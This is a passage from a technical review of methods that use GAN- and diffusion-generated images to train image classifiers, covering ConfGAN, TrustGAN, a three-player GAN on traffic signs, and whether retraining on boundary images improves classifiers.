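ConfGAN, from *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reverses the generator's aim. The generator's loss rewards images that the classifier scores confidently and the discriminator classifies as fake. The classifier is still trained towards a uniform output on these images, so it works against the generator and has much more to learn from them. If a ten-class network gives one class a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss with respect to that class's logit is $0.99 - 0.1 = 0.89$, compared with zero for an image with even scores.

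The paper compares the two approaches on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in 47 classes. Lee and colleagues' generator made complete characters similar to real ones, while ConfGAN made well-defined fragments. Uniform targets suit fragments better, because a legible character has a correct label.

ConfGAN detected Fashion-MNIST images as unfamiliar almost as well as a classifier trained with Fashion-MNIST itself as outliers. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar data, ConfGAN's AUROC averaged about 12% higher than the earlier method's. The paper doesn't report accuracy or calibration, so either may have worsened.

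du Mas des Bourboux (2022), in *TrustGAN*, removes the discriminator. The generator's loss has three equal parts, which reward a high top score, different images for different latent vectors, and different scores for different latent vectors. In each round the generator takes a step, then the classifier trains towards uniform scores on generated images, then on real ones. By default, 10% of the generated batches come from stored earlier versions of the generator, to prevent mode collapse.

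On MNIST, accuracy was 99% with either ordinary training or TrustGAN. Confidence on unfamiliar images fell sharply, on a scale where 0 means ten equal scores and 1 means certainty:

| Unfamiliar images | Mean confidence, ordinary | Mean confidence, TrustGAN | Share above 0.9, ordinary | Share above 0.9, TrustGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.84 | 0.031 | 57% | 0.10% |
| CIFAR-10, one colour channel | 0.71 | 0.031 | 28% | 0.18% |

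Training on the generated images showed no sign of harming recognition of ordinary digits. With either training method, the classifier labelled 98% of test digits correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9. Harm was a risk because, without a discriminator that rewards fakes, nothing in the generator's loss keeps it from drawing a perfect seven. Such an image would earn a high score, and training on it would make the classifier less confident about sevens. Training on real digits counteracts this, and du Mas des Bourboux keeps the generator smaller than the classifier to limit its attacks.

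The gain is again in detecting unfamiliar inputs, and clothes and photographs are easy cases because they look nothing like digits. The average loss on test digits fell from 0.034 to 0.027, which may reflect slightly better calibration, but du Mas des Bourboux doesn't measure calibration error. The experiment doesn't test whether the classifier gets better at handling images that look partly like a five and partly like a three.

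### Traffic signs with their intended labels

Vandenhende, De Brabandere and colleagues (2019), in *A Three-Player GAN*, aim for accuracy. They start from a pretrained conditional GAN and subtract the classification loss from the generator's loss:

$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} - \lambda\,\big(-\log f_a(G(z,a))\big)$$

The generator earns more as the classifier gives its intended class $a$ a lower score, while the classifier trains to recognise that class. The reward has no upper limit, and the easiest way to earn it is to draw a different sign. Vandenhende and colleagues therefore keep $\lambda$ small, so that realism takes priority. (Their printed schedule for $\lambda$ gives negative values, which would reward easy images. They presumably meant a rise from 0 to 0.1.)

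The method was tested on simulated traffic signs in 14 classes, in clear weather, rain, snow and darkness. The training images came from only a few sequences of a camera approaching a sign.

| Classifier's training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real only | 83.38% |
| Real and ordinary generated | 83.23% |
| Real and hard generated | 85.41% |
| Ordinary generated only | 77.08% |
| Hard generated only | 79.83% |

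The second row is the important control because it shows that adding generated images alone did not help. Adding hard images removed about an eighth of the errors. But the paper gives no error margins, and the two-point improvement could partly reflect chance in training. It also reports no calibration or detection results, and nobody checked whether the hard images still showed the intended signs.

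Vandenhende and colleagues' toy example is closer to retraining on GASTeN's images. They trained a linear classifier on eight points per class, froze it, and trained a generator to find difficult points. They then added those points to the training data and trained a new classifier from the same starting weights. They conclude from a plot that the difficult points regularise the boundary, meaning they stop it from following the few real points too closely. They give no error rate for the new boundary.

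In a second example with overlapping classes, the generator put its points in the overlap, where either label can be correct. The intended labels are accurate there only if they occur in the same proportions as in real data. If the generator puts images labeled as fives where most real digits are threes, retraining on them moves the boundary the wrong way.

### Recent retraining results

In *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, Kua and Song (2026) tested ordinary generated images, not boundary images, with four kinds of generator and four classifier designs. The generators learned only from the classifiers' own training images. Compared with training on real images alone, accuracy stayed about the same on Fashion-MNIST and fell slightly on MNIST with two of the generators. Accuracy clearly improved on colour photographs, especially for less accurate classifiers, but ordinary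 augmentation such as cropping and flipping matched most of the largest gains with the same number of training steps.

They also point out that the gain from generated images can't exceed the gap between the current classifier and the best classifier of the same design. An MNIST classifier with 99.1% accuracy can gain at most 0.9 percentage points. Boundary images would probably raise accuracy on the ordinary test set by much less, since correcting all 12 ambiguous test digits counted for *Bayes-TrEx* would add at most 0.12 points. Unchanged test accuracy therefore doesn't show that retraining failed.

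Their theory offers little reassurance about training on boundary images. If a classifier trains on $\alpha$ generated images per real one, their upper limit on its excess error contains the term

$$\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d_{\text{TV}}$$

where $d_{\text{TV}}$ measures the difference between the real and generated distributions, from 0 to 1. A generator that draws only from the most ambiguous 1% of real images has a distance of 0.99. With $\alpha = 1$, the term is also 0.99, so the limit allows almost any loss of accuracy. This is a worst case, and correctly labelled boundary images might still help, but the theory by Kua and Song can't guarantee it.

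Generated images help classifiers resist small adversarial changes. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking of adversarial robustness, use generated data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet from combining diffusion-generated images with features from the diffusion model. These results are about resistance to small changes, not about how a classifier labels ambiguous digits.

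*High Cursive Complex Character Recognition using GAN External Classifier* (2025) adds noise to GAN images of handwritten characters and keeps only those that the classifier scores above a threshold, which it gives as both 0.7 and 0.8. This is the opposite of boundary training, which uses images the classifier is unsure about. For an image with a score of 0.8 and a target of 1, the loss gradient has size 0.2, and it shrinks as the score rises. The filter therefore makes wrong labels less likely but discards the images that would change the classifier most.

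### Would a new generator find new failures?

Boundary images will still exist after even the best retraining, because any gradual change from a clear five to a clear three passes through a score of 0.5. Successful retraining should change what those images look like. If legible fives with a faint pattern of noise scored 0.5 before retraining, most boundary images afterwards should be digits that people also disagree about.

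ACD is a poor way to check this. Training the classifier to give the two classes equal scores makes it less confident around the boundary, so a new generator will have a lower ACD even if the boundary hasn't moved. Human answers would show whether the images have changed. For unrestricted adversarial examples, a new generator's success rate is more informative, as long as people confirm the intended labels.

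None of the four joint methods was tested against a new generator after training. Two include measures against forgetting or repetition, which suggests that old weaknesses can return as the classifier fixes others. TrustGAN reuses old generators, and the three-player GAN keeps images from its initial generator so that the classifier doesn't forget early difficult examples. A defence may also fail against a different kind of search. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a defence that later researchers broke by searching a generative model for the worst changes to an image.

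A direct test would be to retrain one copy of a classifier on boundary images with human labels and another on the same number of ordinary generated images. Researchers would then train several new generators, each with different starting weights, to produce boundary images for each copy, and have people label the images without knowing which copy they came from. If legible digits become rarer only among the first copy's images, retraining on boundary images has moved the boundary closer to where people place it.
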